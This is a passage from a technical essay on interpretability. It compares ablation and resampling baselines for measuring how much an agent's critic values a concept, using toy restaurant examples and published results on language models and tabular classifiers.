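| Simulated hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
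| Simulated dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Simulated humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Simulated humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

Lin and colleagues argue that planning gets in the way of correcting the critic's errors, even though this agent was constantly collecting new experience. The planner chooses what the agent does and often avoids places where the policy alone would have gone, so the critic's mistakes about those places go uncorrected. In their toy example, an agent that starts on the left always finds a reward of 10 and never visits a second end state that its critic overrates. When it later starts on the right, it goes to the wrong place because that score was never corrected. They also show that looking several steps ahead makes an agent less dependent on its critic, so good performance is weak evidence that the critic's scores are accurate.

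Picking the plan with the highest score favors overestimates, but edited plans aren't picked this way, so we can't assume their scores are usually too high. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the critic's error on each is independently +5 or −5 with equal probability. A planner that picks the plan with the top score will overestimate its value unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An investigator who decides in advance to remove one concept and scores only the resulting plan is as likely to get an error of −5 as +5. The concept gets too little credit if the edited plan's score is too high, and too much if the score is too low.

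Measurements on the same type of agent show errors in both directions. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated values early in training on a simulated running dog and underestimated them by the end. They also tested a critic from an agent trained without planning on the behaviour of a much stronger agent. It greatly underestimated the results and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A critic that scores unfamiliar plans this similarly could make an important concept look irrelevant, because removing the concept would barely change the score.

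The critic's overestimates and underestimates may not cancel out over many ablations. *SMAC* lists pessimism, training the critic to give low scores to actions outside the data, as one of the usual remedies. This makes sense for an agent that has to avoid actions that only look good. But if a critic has learned to mark down anything unfamiliar, removing almost any concept may lower the score just because the remaining plan is unfamiliar. Concepts in general will then look more valuable than they are.

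An investigator can also reintroduce selection by removing 500 concepts one at a time and reporting the ten largest effects. This is a search for extreme scores, much like a planner's. Some of those ten concepts will matter a great deal to the critic, and others will be on the list because removing them happened to produce the largest errors in its scores.

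## Choosing what to put in the concept's place

Split a plan into a concept c and the rest of the plan, r. The swap question then gives the concept a credit of

V(c, r) − V(b, r),

where b is the baseline. Investigators usually pick b without looking at r. They use zero, the concept's average value, its value in a random other case, or a constant tuned to disturb the output as little as possible. Some copy the value from a near-identical case that lacks the concept. No choice of b can rescue the restaurant example, in which eating (A) and paying (B) always went together and training left the score of an unpaid meal open. But the choice can halve a credit or reduce it to nothing, and it changes what the number means.

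### Zero

The simplest credit is V(c, r) − V(0, r). It needs no data, and it makes sense if 0 means "absent" in the representation. It does in the restaurant plans, where B is 1 if the diner pays and 0 if not. But another programmer might have used +1 for paying and −1 for not paying. The critic 6B would then become 3 + 3B, which gives each plan the same score as before. Setting B to 0 would leave a score of 3 instead of 0, so the credit for paying would fall from 6 to 3. With 11 for paying and 10 for not paying, the equivalent critic would be 6(B − 10), and the credit would be 66.

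Zero is therefore reasonable for a yes-or-no flag, or for a feature that is usually off. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that a network can learn to treat zero as "no information" if it is trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero. Without training of this kind, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral inside a network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", although they use it in their main experiments.

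Suppose a quantity inside the network always lies between 48 and 52. Setting it to zero removes both the small variation that distinguishes one case from another and a constant of about 50 that later parts of the network may rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Replacing a head's output with zero removes its average as well as the variation around it, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. A large effect from zeroing may therefore be weak evidence about how the network distinguishes cases.

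An experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, gives some idea of the difference. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) looked for the smallest part of the model that could still predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym. They removed components one by one, replacing each with either zeros or averages. Accuracy collapsed once they had replaced more than about 20% of the model with zeros, but they could replace 33% with averages, leaving only two attention heads along with the model's other layers, and still get every test case right. They suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution.

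### Averages and random draws

Using the average gives a credit of V(c, r) − V(c̄, r), where c̄ is the concept's mean over some reference set of plans. The credit then no longer depends on notation, at least for shifts and changes of scale. The average of B is 0.5, 0 or 10.5 in the three notations, but the credit under 6B is 3 in each.

The average is a sensible baseline for a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the length of a journey, if the critic's response to it is roughly linear. It is an odd baseline for a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the plan includes a payment, because the average falls between yes and no, where no real plan can be. *Beyond Importance* (2026) recommends the average as a way to remove something without distributional shock "by construction". That claim seems too strong, because an average can easily be a value that never occurs. Grant and colleagues' small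 network classed the average of two "yes" states as a "no".

Another option is marginal resampling, which takes the concept's value from a randomly chosen other plan. The credit is

V(c, r) − E[V(c′, r)],

where c′ is the borrowed value and E is the average over many draws. Every c′ is a value the concept really takes, so the critic never has to score half a payment. The method assumes that any such value can go with any r, which fails whenever the concept and the rest of the plan depend on each other.

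In the restaurant example, half the draws supply B = 1 and leave the plan alone, while the other half supply B = 0 and produce the unpaid meal. The credit for paying is therefore half of what zero gives. These are the credits for the five critics that fit the training plans, with a sixth added:

| Critic | Zero | Average | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3A + 3B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
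| 10A − 4B | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| 6AB | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6AB² | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

The average and the random draws agree for the first five critics because their scores are linear in B, but the sixth critic's score is curved. With B at 0.5, its score is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the average baseline gives paying a credit of 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Random draws produce scores of 6 and 0 equally often, for an average of 3, so they give paying a credit of 6 − 3 = 3.

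The critics 6AB and 6AB² give the same score to every plan in which the diner either pays or doesn't, including the unpaid meal, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The extra 1.5 in the last row therefore comes entirely from scoring half a payment, a case nobody meant to evaluate. A critic that flattens out as B rises would produce an error in the opposite direction.

Both methods also make the credit depend on how common the concept is. If a concept is a yes-or-no flag that appears in a share q of the reference plans, and the critic responds to it linearly, its credit in a plan that includes it is (1 − q) times the credit it would get if it were replaced with zero. A concept that adds 10 points gets a credit of 5 if half the reference plans include it, 1 if nine in ten do, and 0 if they all do. If every reference plan for a robot starts with a charged battery, the battery gets no credit,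 however much the critic depends on it.

That isn't a mistake if the investigator wants to know how this plan differs from the usual ones, but the reference plans then have to be part of the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference set, the replacement value and the output measure among the choices researchers often leave unstated.

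### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* loses information that the removed value carried, and *spoofing* inserts new information that is false. A spoofed value may make the network treat one case as a different, ordinary case, or it may contradict the rest of the state, so the network does something it never did in training.

Replacing a component's value can add false information as well as remove true information. Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each answer a probability of one half, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Both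 edits remove all the component's information about the true input, so the loss beyond 0.69 comes from the false information.

This distinction is finer than the one between on-distribution and off-distribution states. Li and Janson point out that a network's internal values nearly determine one another, so almost any edit to one of them produces a combination that would not occur naturally. Some of these edits are harmless, and spoofing can happen even when the edited state is natural, as in the two-input example.

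To measure deletion alone, they propose replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. If a is the component and M(x, b) is the network's output on input x with the component held at b, the constant is

b* = the value of b that minimises E[L(M(x, b), M(x))],

where M(x) is the normal output, L measures how far apart two outputs are, and E averages over the inputs for some task. There is no formula for b*, so they start from the average and adjust it in small steps.

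Zero, the average, a random draw and b* don't depend on the input, so each removes all the information the component carried about it. Li and Janson argue that any damage the others do beyond that of b* must therefore come from spoofing. They also prove that no replacement independent of the input does less damage than b*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as b*, so its average damage is at least as high.

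They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They removed each of 156 components in turn and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, which they call the loss gap. For the median component, replacing it with the tuned constant gave a loss gap 11.1% as large as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as large as using the average and 17.7% as large as using random draws. By their argument, spoofing typically accounted for at least two thirds of the damage measured by the older methods.

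The result is from 2024 and covers one task in a small model. The argument also has a gap, which Li and Janson partly concede. A constant tuned to keep the output unchanged may succeed by activating another mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But if it happens, not all of the extra damage under the other methods comes from spoofing, and the tuned constant makes the component look less important than it is.

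A later comparison found no clear advantage for the tuned constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task, compared different replacement values within the same search method. On GPT-2 and the sentences about names, the error was 0.30 with tuned constants, 0.29 with averages and 0.75 for a random selection of parts. Values copied from matched cases gave an error of only 0.03, but the benchmark also used matched cases to judge the answers, which favours a search that uses them. On one specially built network, where the right answer was known in advance, averages scored 0.78, tuned constants 0.77 and matched cases 0.73 (higher is better).

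### Least damage for a critic

Li and Janson's loss gap uses the intact network's own output as the target, so it can never be negative and it is reasonable to look for the smallest gap. A value attribution, however, can be positive or negative, and making it smaller doesn't make it more accurate. An investigator would therefore have to decide what to minimise before tuning a constant for a critic.

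Minimising the credit itself would be a bad idea. The lowest credit comes from the baseline that makes the edited plan score highest, so the search would favour plans that the critic overestimates, much as a planner does. For the critic 10A − 4B, the credit has no minimum. Setting B to −100 raises the edited meal's score to 410 and gives the concept of paying a credit of −404, and lower values of B reduce the credit further.

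Another possibility is to compare the edited plans' scores with the results the agent actually got. That measures how much a concept improves the critic's accuracy, not how much value the critic assigns to it. Suppose a critic wrongly adds 5 points whenever a plan involves a red car. Removing the red car would make its predictions more accurate, but the value attribution should still be +5.

The closest equivalent of Li and Janson's loss is the average squared change in the score,

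E[(V(c, r) − V(b, r))²],

taken over a set of natural plans. The investigator would use this to choose b and then report the ordinary signed credit. At the minimum, if the critic is smooth, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so

E[(V(c, r) − V(b, r)) × V′(b, r)] = 0,

where V′ is the critic's sensitivity to the concept at the baseline. The credits, weighted by that sensitivity, average zero over the reference plans.

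If the critic is additive, its sensitivity to the concept is the same everywhere, so the equation gives the average as the tuned constant, and the plain credits add up to zero. Li and Janson show more generally that the average is the best constant whenever the output is linear in the component and the slope doesn't depend on the component's value. Tuning therefore gains nothing over the average for the kind of critic Byrnes describes, to the extent that the critic is additive.

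The method biases attributions towards zero in one sense, because it chooses the constant that minimises their root mean square. For example, the additive concept adds 10 points and appears in nine plans out of ten. With zero as the constant, it gets +10 in each of those nine plans and 0 in the tenth. With the tuned constant, it gets +1 in each of the nine and −9 in the tenth. Someone who saw only the +1 could easily conclude that the concept hardly affects the critic's score.

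The restaurant critic 6AB shows a stronger version of the effect. In every training plan that includes eating, B is already 1, and in the other plans B makes no difference because A is 0. Holding B at 1 therefore leaves every training score unchanged, so the tuned constant is 1 and paying gets a credit of 0, compared with 3 when B is replaced by its average and 6 when it is replaced by zero. Eating also gets 0, for the same reason, though the plan scores 6. For the critic 6B, the tuned constant is 0.5 and paying gets 3. These two critics agree on every training plan, so even with tuning, the credit still depends on what training left undetermined.

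A credit of 0 under 6AB correctly shows that the critic could score its usual plans just as well if B never changed. That may be useful to know, but it doesn't show how the critic responds to payment.

There is also a disagreement about what "without" means. Li and Janson want the network to have no information about the component's original value. An investigator who removes the payment from a plan may instead want the critic to score the plan as one in which nobody paid, and setting B to 0 does that. Li and Janson would count this as spoofing, because the critic receives definite information that differs from the original, but for this investigator it is the purpose of the edit. The spoofing that matters for both is the contradictory kind, where the plan still includes the meal and the critic has never scored a meal that nobody paid for. Minimising the squared change does not distinguish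 between the two kinds.

### A value from a matched case

A matched counterfactual replaces the concept with its value in a partner case that lacks the concept but is otherwise as similar as possible. The credit is V(c, r) − V(c*, r), where c* is the partner's value. For the sentences about Mary and John, the partner is the same sentence with different names, which keeps the grammar and the story but removes the information about who should get the apple.

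If the match is perfect, the partner differs from the original plan only in c. The edited plan is then identical to the partner, which really occurred, so it is like the plans the critic was trained on. For example, a day at the seaside might match another day with the same drive, parking and swim but no lunch, and the difference in score would reliably measure lunch's value. A baseline that ignores the rest of the plan can't provide this reliability.

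Perfect partners exist only for concepts that vary independently of the rest of the plan. No restaurant plan includes eating without paying. The nearest case without a payment is the plan to stay at home, where B is 0. Copying that value into the original plan produces the unpaid meal again, so the credits are the same as under zero. Conditional resampling, which draws c* from cases that fit the rest of the plan, handles this differently but has its own problems.

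Li and Janson object that designing the partners takes fresh ingenuity for every task and may be impossible for some. They add that the partner's value can leak information about the original case, since the two are alike on purpose. Even so, they regard matched cases as probably the best of the earlier methods for isolating deletion, and they use them to check their own method, tuned constants. Over the 156 components of GPT-2, the ranking by tuned constants had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by matched cases, compared with 0.825 for averages, 0.828 for random draws and 0.590 for zero.

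A matched credit always compares the concept with one particular alternative, such as taking the train to the seaside instead of driving, so an investigator who uses matched cases should say which alternative the partner contains.

### Putting the baselines on one scale

Matched pairs can also show what the simpler baselines do. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they edited the one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

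Let a be such a neuron's value on the statement given to the model and a′ its value on the partner. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Any replacement value v then has a "dose"

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's signal intact. A dose of 0 sets the neuron's value halfway between true and false. A dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it would have had on the opposite statement, which inverts the signal.

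Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner. The midpoint is 8 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 8 / (−4) = −4, which is four times as far from neutral as a full inversion. For the false statement, Δ is +4 and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. In both cases, zeroing the neuron pushes the model strongly towards "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal.

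The average does better overall. If the reference set has equally many true and false statements, the dose is neutral on average, but it can be far from neutral for individual pairs. The extreme doses occur in pairs whose two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. For example, if the average is 8 and a pair has the values 9.2 and 8.8, the midpoint is 9 and Δ is −0.4, so the dose is −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value with this method.

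If the replacement value is drawn at random from a balanced set of true and false statements, the draws may average out to neutral, but hardly any single draw is neutral. A value from another true statement gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while one from a false statement gives a dose near −1.

The scale also explains the restaurant credits. If the partner of B = 1 is B = 0, then zero has a dose of −1, the average has a dose of 0, and random draws are split between +1 and −1. For any critic that is linear in B, the credit for paying is (1 − λ)/2 times the credit under zero, so the average gives exactly half. This rule fails for the curved critic 6AB² because its score at the midpoint does not equal the average of its scores at the two ends.

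For a critic, then, a neutral value is different from an absent concept. An investigator should aim for a dose of −1 to learn what the plan would score if nobody paid, and for 0 to give the critic no information about payment. Aiming for 0 works only if the critic treats a value in the middle as "unknown", which the investigator has to assume.

Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, with a one-word verdict. They used the scale mainly to explain compensation, in which other parts of a network seem to make up for a removed one. The straight-line response they report holds only for doses between −1 and +1. The scale requires a matched partner, and if a concept has more than two values, the dose can differ between later parts of the network. The scale also describes only the replacement value, so it doesn't reflect that doses of 0 and −1 both leave the restaurant critic with a meal that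 training never covered.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Some findings change little when the baseline changes. Li and Subramani looked for circuits, small groups of components that a language model depends on for a task, in five models and six tasks. They removed each circuit by setting its parts to zero and measured the drop in accuracy, then repeated the main tests using averages instead of zeros. For circuits made of whole attention heads and layers, the drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

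Their conclusions held. Removing a task's neuron circuit still hurt that task more than removing another task's circuit did, by 36.1 percentage points with averages and 29.4 with zeros. Some individual figures changed more. In one Llama model, the extra damage from removing a neuron circuit instead of random neurons fell from 0.49 to 0.36 of the model's normal accuracy. A shift like that wouldn't overturn the claim that the circuit matters, but a similar shift in a signed value attribution could make a small positive credit negative.

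*Beyond Importance* found similar stability when GPT-2 small recalled facts. The same group of components ranked highest with zeros, averages and swapped values, and the main measurement had the same sign with zeros as with averages. But in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several methods for predicting which parts matter did well when the test swapped in values from matched cases and much worse when it used zeros.

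The choice of baseline also matters when an edit replaces most of the network at once. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for sets of 1,000 connections that could handle the sentences about names with a baseline in place of every other connection. For the best sets they found, the loss gap with tuned constants was 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random draws.

Removing one concept from a plan is a small edit, but computing a Shapley value involves running the critic on many plans that consist almost entirely of baselines. The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline for nearly every part of the plan, not only for the concept being measured.

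## Drawing replacements that fit the rest of the plan

Marginal resampling produces unpaid meals because it borrows the value for payment from any recorded plan, including evenings at home. An investigator can avoid this by borrowing only from plans that resemble the one under study. In conditional resampling, the investigator draws the concept's value from its distribution given everything else in the plan, scores each completed plan, and averages the scores. With c for the concept and r for the rest of the plan, both methods give a credit of

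V(c, r) − E[V(c′, r)].

Marginal resampling draws c′ from p(c′), the concept's distribution over all plans, while conditional resampling draws it from p(c′ | r), the concept's distribution over plans with the same r.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example using a network they trained on census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The records include each person's marital status and relationship to others in the household. If a record has "never married" and the investigator hides the relationship, marginal resampling will sometimes fill in "husband", and the network will score a husband who never married. Conditional resampling draws only from relationships that occur among people who never married.

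The two methods also ranked the columns differently. With marginal draws, the network seemed to depend more on marital status than on relationship. With conditional draws, the two columns got equal credit because they are closely correlated.

For an agent's critic, it is natural to draw replacements from the agent's own cases. Beechey and colleagues use the states the agent visits under its current policy, weighted by how often it visits them. The credit then depends on the agent's behavior as well as on its critic. If the agent starts taking the train more often, the credit for driving can change even if the critic scores every plan as before.

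### Natural cases, or the critic's own response

Supporters of conditional resampling argue that a model should be judged on the kind of input it was built for. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes this position and concludes that there is compelling evidence against using attributions that depend on anything outside the data manifold, which is roughly the natural distribution.

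Some of the best evidence for this side comes from deliberately tampering with a model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) took a census model whose predictions depend on a person's sex and retrained it only on unnatural inputs, to reverse that dependence there while keeping it the same on natural ones. The new model made the same prediction as the old one on more than 99% of test records. An attribution method that scores unnatural records could therefore make the model's bias look much smaller, or even reversed, although the model still treated real people much as before.

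This matters even if nobody tampers with an agent's critic. In the restaurant example, the starting weights alone could move the credit for paying from 3 to −4 without changing the score of any plan the agent had considered.

The other side distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature from a model is an intervention on the model's inputs. An observer who learns that a plan includes a parking fee can infer that it probably includes a car, but writing a parking fee into the critic's input doesn't add a car to it. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the correct way to drop a feature is to use the unconditional average, as marginal resampling does, and that attempts to "improve" it by conditioning are a mistake. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*,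 likewise calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound because it fills in missing causal information with assumptions.

Conditional resampling can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Marginal resampling correctly gave body mass index no credit, but conditional resampling gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues think this could help find bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through other columns even after its developer has removed that attribute. But it would mislead anyone who took the credit as a description of the model's formula.

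Practical tests haven't settled the matter. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones, and no version was best on every measure. They also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, though explanations made them more confident.

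### Both faults at one restaurant

The restaurant example shows what each side is worried about. Every plan that includes eating (A) also includes paying (B), so conditional resampling always puts the payment back, and the credit for paying is 6 − 6 = 0. This is true even for the critic 6B, whose score depends only on paying.

The opposite fault appears if an observer starts with no information about the plan. The expected score is then 3, the average of the scores for a paid meal and an evening at home. Learning that B is 1 raises it to 6, because a plan that includes paying must also include a meal. Paying therefore gets a credit of 3, even under the critic 6A, which ignores payment. Shapley values average the two orders of learning A and B, so they give eating and paying 1.5 each under both of these critics and every other critic that fits the training plans.

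Conditional credits therefore depend only on the natural plans, their scores and how often they occur, not on anything that training left undetermined. But they can't distinguish 6A from 6B.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on which plans the critic will have to score in future. If the agent will only ever consider paid meals and evenings at home, 6A and 6B are the same critic for every practical purpose. But if the agent discovers that it could leave without paying, its critic will have to score an unpaid meal, which 6A scores at 6 and 6B at 0. The household robot's developer is in a similar position. If the owner has always been pleased when the kitchen was tidy and never otherwise, conditional resampling splits the credit equally between the two concepts, so the developer gets no warning of what the robot will do when it finds a way to get one without the other. The swap question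 at least concerns the right plan, though its answer may change with a little more training.

A milder form of the first fault remains when the concept is sometimes absent. Suppose a friend pays in one restaurant plan in ten, so the plan has no bill, and these plans are worth 10 while the others are worth 6. Comparing the two groups directly gives paying a credit of 6 − 10 = −4. Conditional resampling puts the bill back in nine draws out of ten, so the comparison score is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 and the credit is 6 − 6.4 = −0.4.

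For any concept that is either present or absent, the credit in a plan that includes it is

P(absent | r) × [V(present, r) − V(absent, r)].

Dividing the credit by the probability recovers the direct comparison, here −0.4 / 0.1 = −4. This becomes less reliable as the concept becomes harder to avoid. If one meal in a thousand is unpaid, the credit is −0.004 and the estimate depends on a few cases. If no meals are unpaid, the division is 0/0 and gives no estimate.

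### Matching on recorded cases

The simplest way to draw conditionally is to find recorded plans with the same r, copy their values for the concept, and score the completed plans. If the match is exact, each completed plan is a recorded plan, so it can't be off-distribution.

Exact matches become scarce as plans gain parts. If a plan has 20 other parts, each either present or absent, those parts can combine in about a million ways, and often the only record that matches is the plan itself. The method then puts the original concept back and reports a credit of 0, the same credit it would give a concept that doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues point out that relying on recorded combinations often gives plausible cases a probability of zero, even in large samples.

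Looser matching finds more cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, for example, gave nearby records more weight in their conditional versions. But a value from a plan that only resembles this one may not fit it, so the edited plan can again include an unpaid meal. When deciding how close a match should be, the investigator has to balance this risk against the risk of finding too few matches.

A trained network can also replace the search. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* offers two techniques. In the first, a network learns to fill in missing features from the others. In the second, a network learns to predict the model's average output directly from an incomplete input, so there is no completed plan for an investigator to inspect. Both networks need enough natural cases without the concept to learn from. If every restaurant plan includes a payment, a well-trained network of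 the first kind will put the payment back, and one of the second kind will predict 6.

A less demanding approach is to match only on the part that causes the unnatural combinations. In the French motor insurance data, that part was the driver's age, which is closely tied to the claims score. Rozenfeld took 50 drivers of each age from 18 to 80 and drew each driver's replacement values only from drivers of the same age. This is no harder to compute than ordinary marginal resampling, and it avoids most of the unnatural combinations. But because age is the same in every comparison, it gets no credit, and its effect moves into the starting prediction, which differs by age.

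Rozenfeld gives this effect back to age, reasoning that age influences the claims score and not the other way round. That seems safe for drivers, but the choice of causal direction can change the credit a great deal. In Rozenfeld's bent-line example, a flag is on exactly when the input X is positive. With slopes of 1 and 2, X equal to 2, and the same line and data in both cases, the flag gets a credit of 0 if X determines the flag and about 1.2 if the flag determines the sign of X.

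Frye and colleagues also use causal information, always introducing causes before their effects when they compute Shapley values. In the census data, this changed sex from a minor feature into the one with the most credit, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. In the restaurant example, putting the meal before the bill gives eating 3 and paying 0, whichever critic is used. Because the causal order alone determines this split, the result still can't show whether the critic responds to the meal or to the payment, though it may be a sensible account of why the plan is worth 6.

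### Causal scrubbing

A researcher's hypothesis about how a network works can also determine which cases are similar enough to exchange. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses these exchanges to test the hypothesis.

One of its examples is a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, one internal unit checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another checks whether the second is, and the network answers "yes" if either check succeeds, regardless of the third number. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, the first unit's value on one input should work equally well on the other. Anything that doesn't matter under the hypothesis, such as the third number, can come from any input.

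The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each step it picks a random case that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, takes the value from that case, and does the same for whatever fed into that value. It makes as many replacements at once as the hypothesis allows, then measures how well the network still performs. A large drop in performance means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and the most detailed version preserved 72%. They also studied a two-layer language model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen before. Their first explanation preserved only 35% of performance, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

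Causal scrubbing can test a claim about a critic, such as "this critic responds only to eating", though it isn't designed to produce a value attribution. Under that claim payment is irrelevant, so the test takes it from a random plan. Critic 6A passes because its scores don't change, while critic 6B fails because half of the paid meals lose their 6 points. Scrubbing can distinguish the two critics here only because it has gone back to marginal resampling and is scoring unpaid meals.

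A less specific hypothesis avoids the unpaid meals but can't distinguish eating from paying. Suppose the critic 6B has an internal unit that is active when the plan includes a payment, and a researcher claims that it detects eating. Scrubbing would exchange the unit's values between two plans that both include eating, or two that both omit it. The plans in each pair also match on payment, so nothing changes and the false claim passes. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't separate two features that are perfectly correlated in the data.

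It also can't perform a swap when the data contains no matching case. One of Redwood Research's examples is a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so a hypothesis that depends on those features can't be tested with other recorded cases. Generating new cases would help if the generator can produce the combination.

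False explanations can also pass because scrubbing can reduce variation in the network. Suppose two terms are always both +1 or both −1, and the two cases are equally likely. Their sum has a variance of 4, but if the researcher draws the terms independently, the variance falls to 2. If that variation was harming the network's performance, scrubbing improves performance and the explanation looks better than it is.

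Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that causal scrubbing was still by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. Shlegeris thought its main contribution had been negative results, which led the group to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

### Discarding replacements that don't fit

Another approach keeps the marginal draws but throws away the ones that produce strange plans. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define a region Z of acceptable states and average the score only over draws that land inside it. For a single concept with marginal draws, the comparison score is

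E[V(c′, r) × 1{(c′, r) in Z}] / P((c′, r) in Z),

where 1{…} is 1 if the completed plan is in the region and 0 if not. Z might contain every state above some level of probability, or be the smallest region that holds, say, 99% of the data. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise natural states can stand in for the region, although its mistakes then affect the credit. Once the investigator has the classifier, the method costs about as much as marginal resampling.

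This differs from conditional resampling in how it weights the surviving draws. Suppose half the agent's plans are evenings at home, 45% are paid meals worth 6, and 5% are meals that a friend pays for, worth 10. B is then 1 in 45% of plans and 0 in 55%. If Z includes all three kinds of plan, no draws are discarded, and the comparison score is 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 10 = 8.2. The credit for paying is 6 − 8.2 = −2.2. But if Z is the smallest region that holds 95% of the plans, it excludes the meals a friend pays for. Every surviving draw then puts the payment back, and the credit is 0.

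| Method | Every meal has a bill | One meal in ten has no bill |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of natural cases | No case to compare | −4 |
| Conditional resampling | 0 | −0.4 |
| Marginal resampling | Depends on the critic | −2.2 |
| Marginal draws, restricted to Z | 0 | −2.2, or 0 if Z is narrower |

So when the concept is never absent, the restriction fails in the same way as conditional resampling. If the investigator also forbids the original value, to stop the concept from coming back, no draws are left and the formula divides by zero. That is arguably better than a credit of 0, because it shows that the data can't determine the credit.

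The restricted method does better when concepts are correlated but still separable. Taufiq and colleagues tested it on a function that returned the first of two inputs, whose correlation was 0.85. Conditional resampling gave the irrelevant second input more credit than the first in over 30% of 500 cases, compared with 4% for the restricted method and none for the unrestricted version. The researchers then changed the function so that the second input mattered, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. The unrestricted version then gave the second input more credit in more than half the cases, and the restricted method did so in about 10%.

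They found a similar pattern with records of 6,172 criminal defendants. They built a classifier that used only race on natural records and switched to two irrelevant columns, both correlated with race, on unnatural ones. Marginal and conditional resampling both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than they ranked race first. Marginal resampling did so because it scored unnatural records, and conditional resampling because it gave the irrelevant columns credit for their correlation with race. The restricted method never ranked an irrelevant column first.

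Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in the size of the region. As the region widens, the credit gets closer to that of the plain swap and depends more on unfamiliar states. A narrower region protects better against this but discards more of the comparisons that would show what the critic responds to.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a method that multiplies each score by the probability of the state, which can look like a smoother version of the same idea. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, and the model is exp(x₁²/2), which depends only on x₁. The probability density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by the model cancels the x₁ terms, and the method gives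 x₁ no credit.

### Moving an edited state back towards natural ones

These methods need a way to find values that fit the plan. Inside a neural network, where a state may be a list of thousands of numbers, it can be easier to make the edit first and then repair the result. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repairs the edited state with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise a little at a time.

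Luo and colleagues trained theirs on one billion internal states of Llama language models. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. To repair an edited state z, they mix it with random noise ε,

(1 − t) z + t ε,

and have the diffusion model remove the noise. They set t to 0.5 and used 20 steps. More noise lets the diffusion model correct more, but also preserves less of the edit.

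The repaired states were fairly realistic. On the smaller Llama model, states that the best diffusion model generated from pure noise had a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder and 0.22 between two sets of real states. When the researchers pushed a Llama model towards a concept, such as positive sentiment, the repair let them make the concept stronger at the same level of fluency. But passing unedited states through the repair slightly worsened the language model's predictions, so an investigator using it on a critic should repair both the original and the edited plan before comparing their scores.

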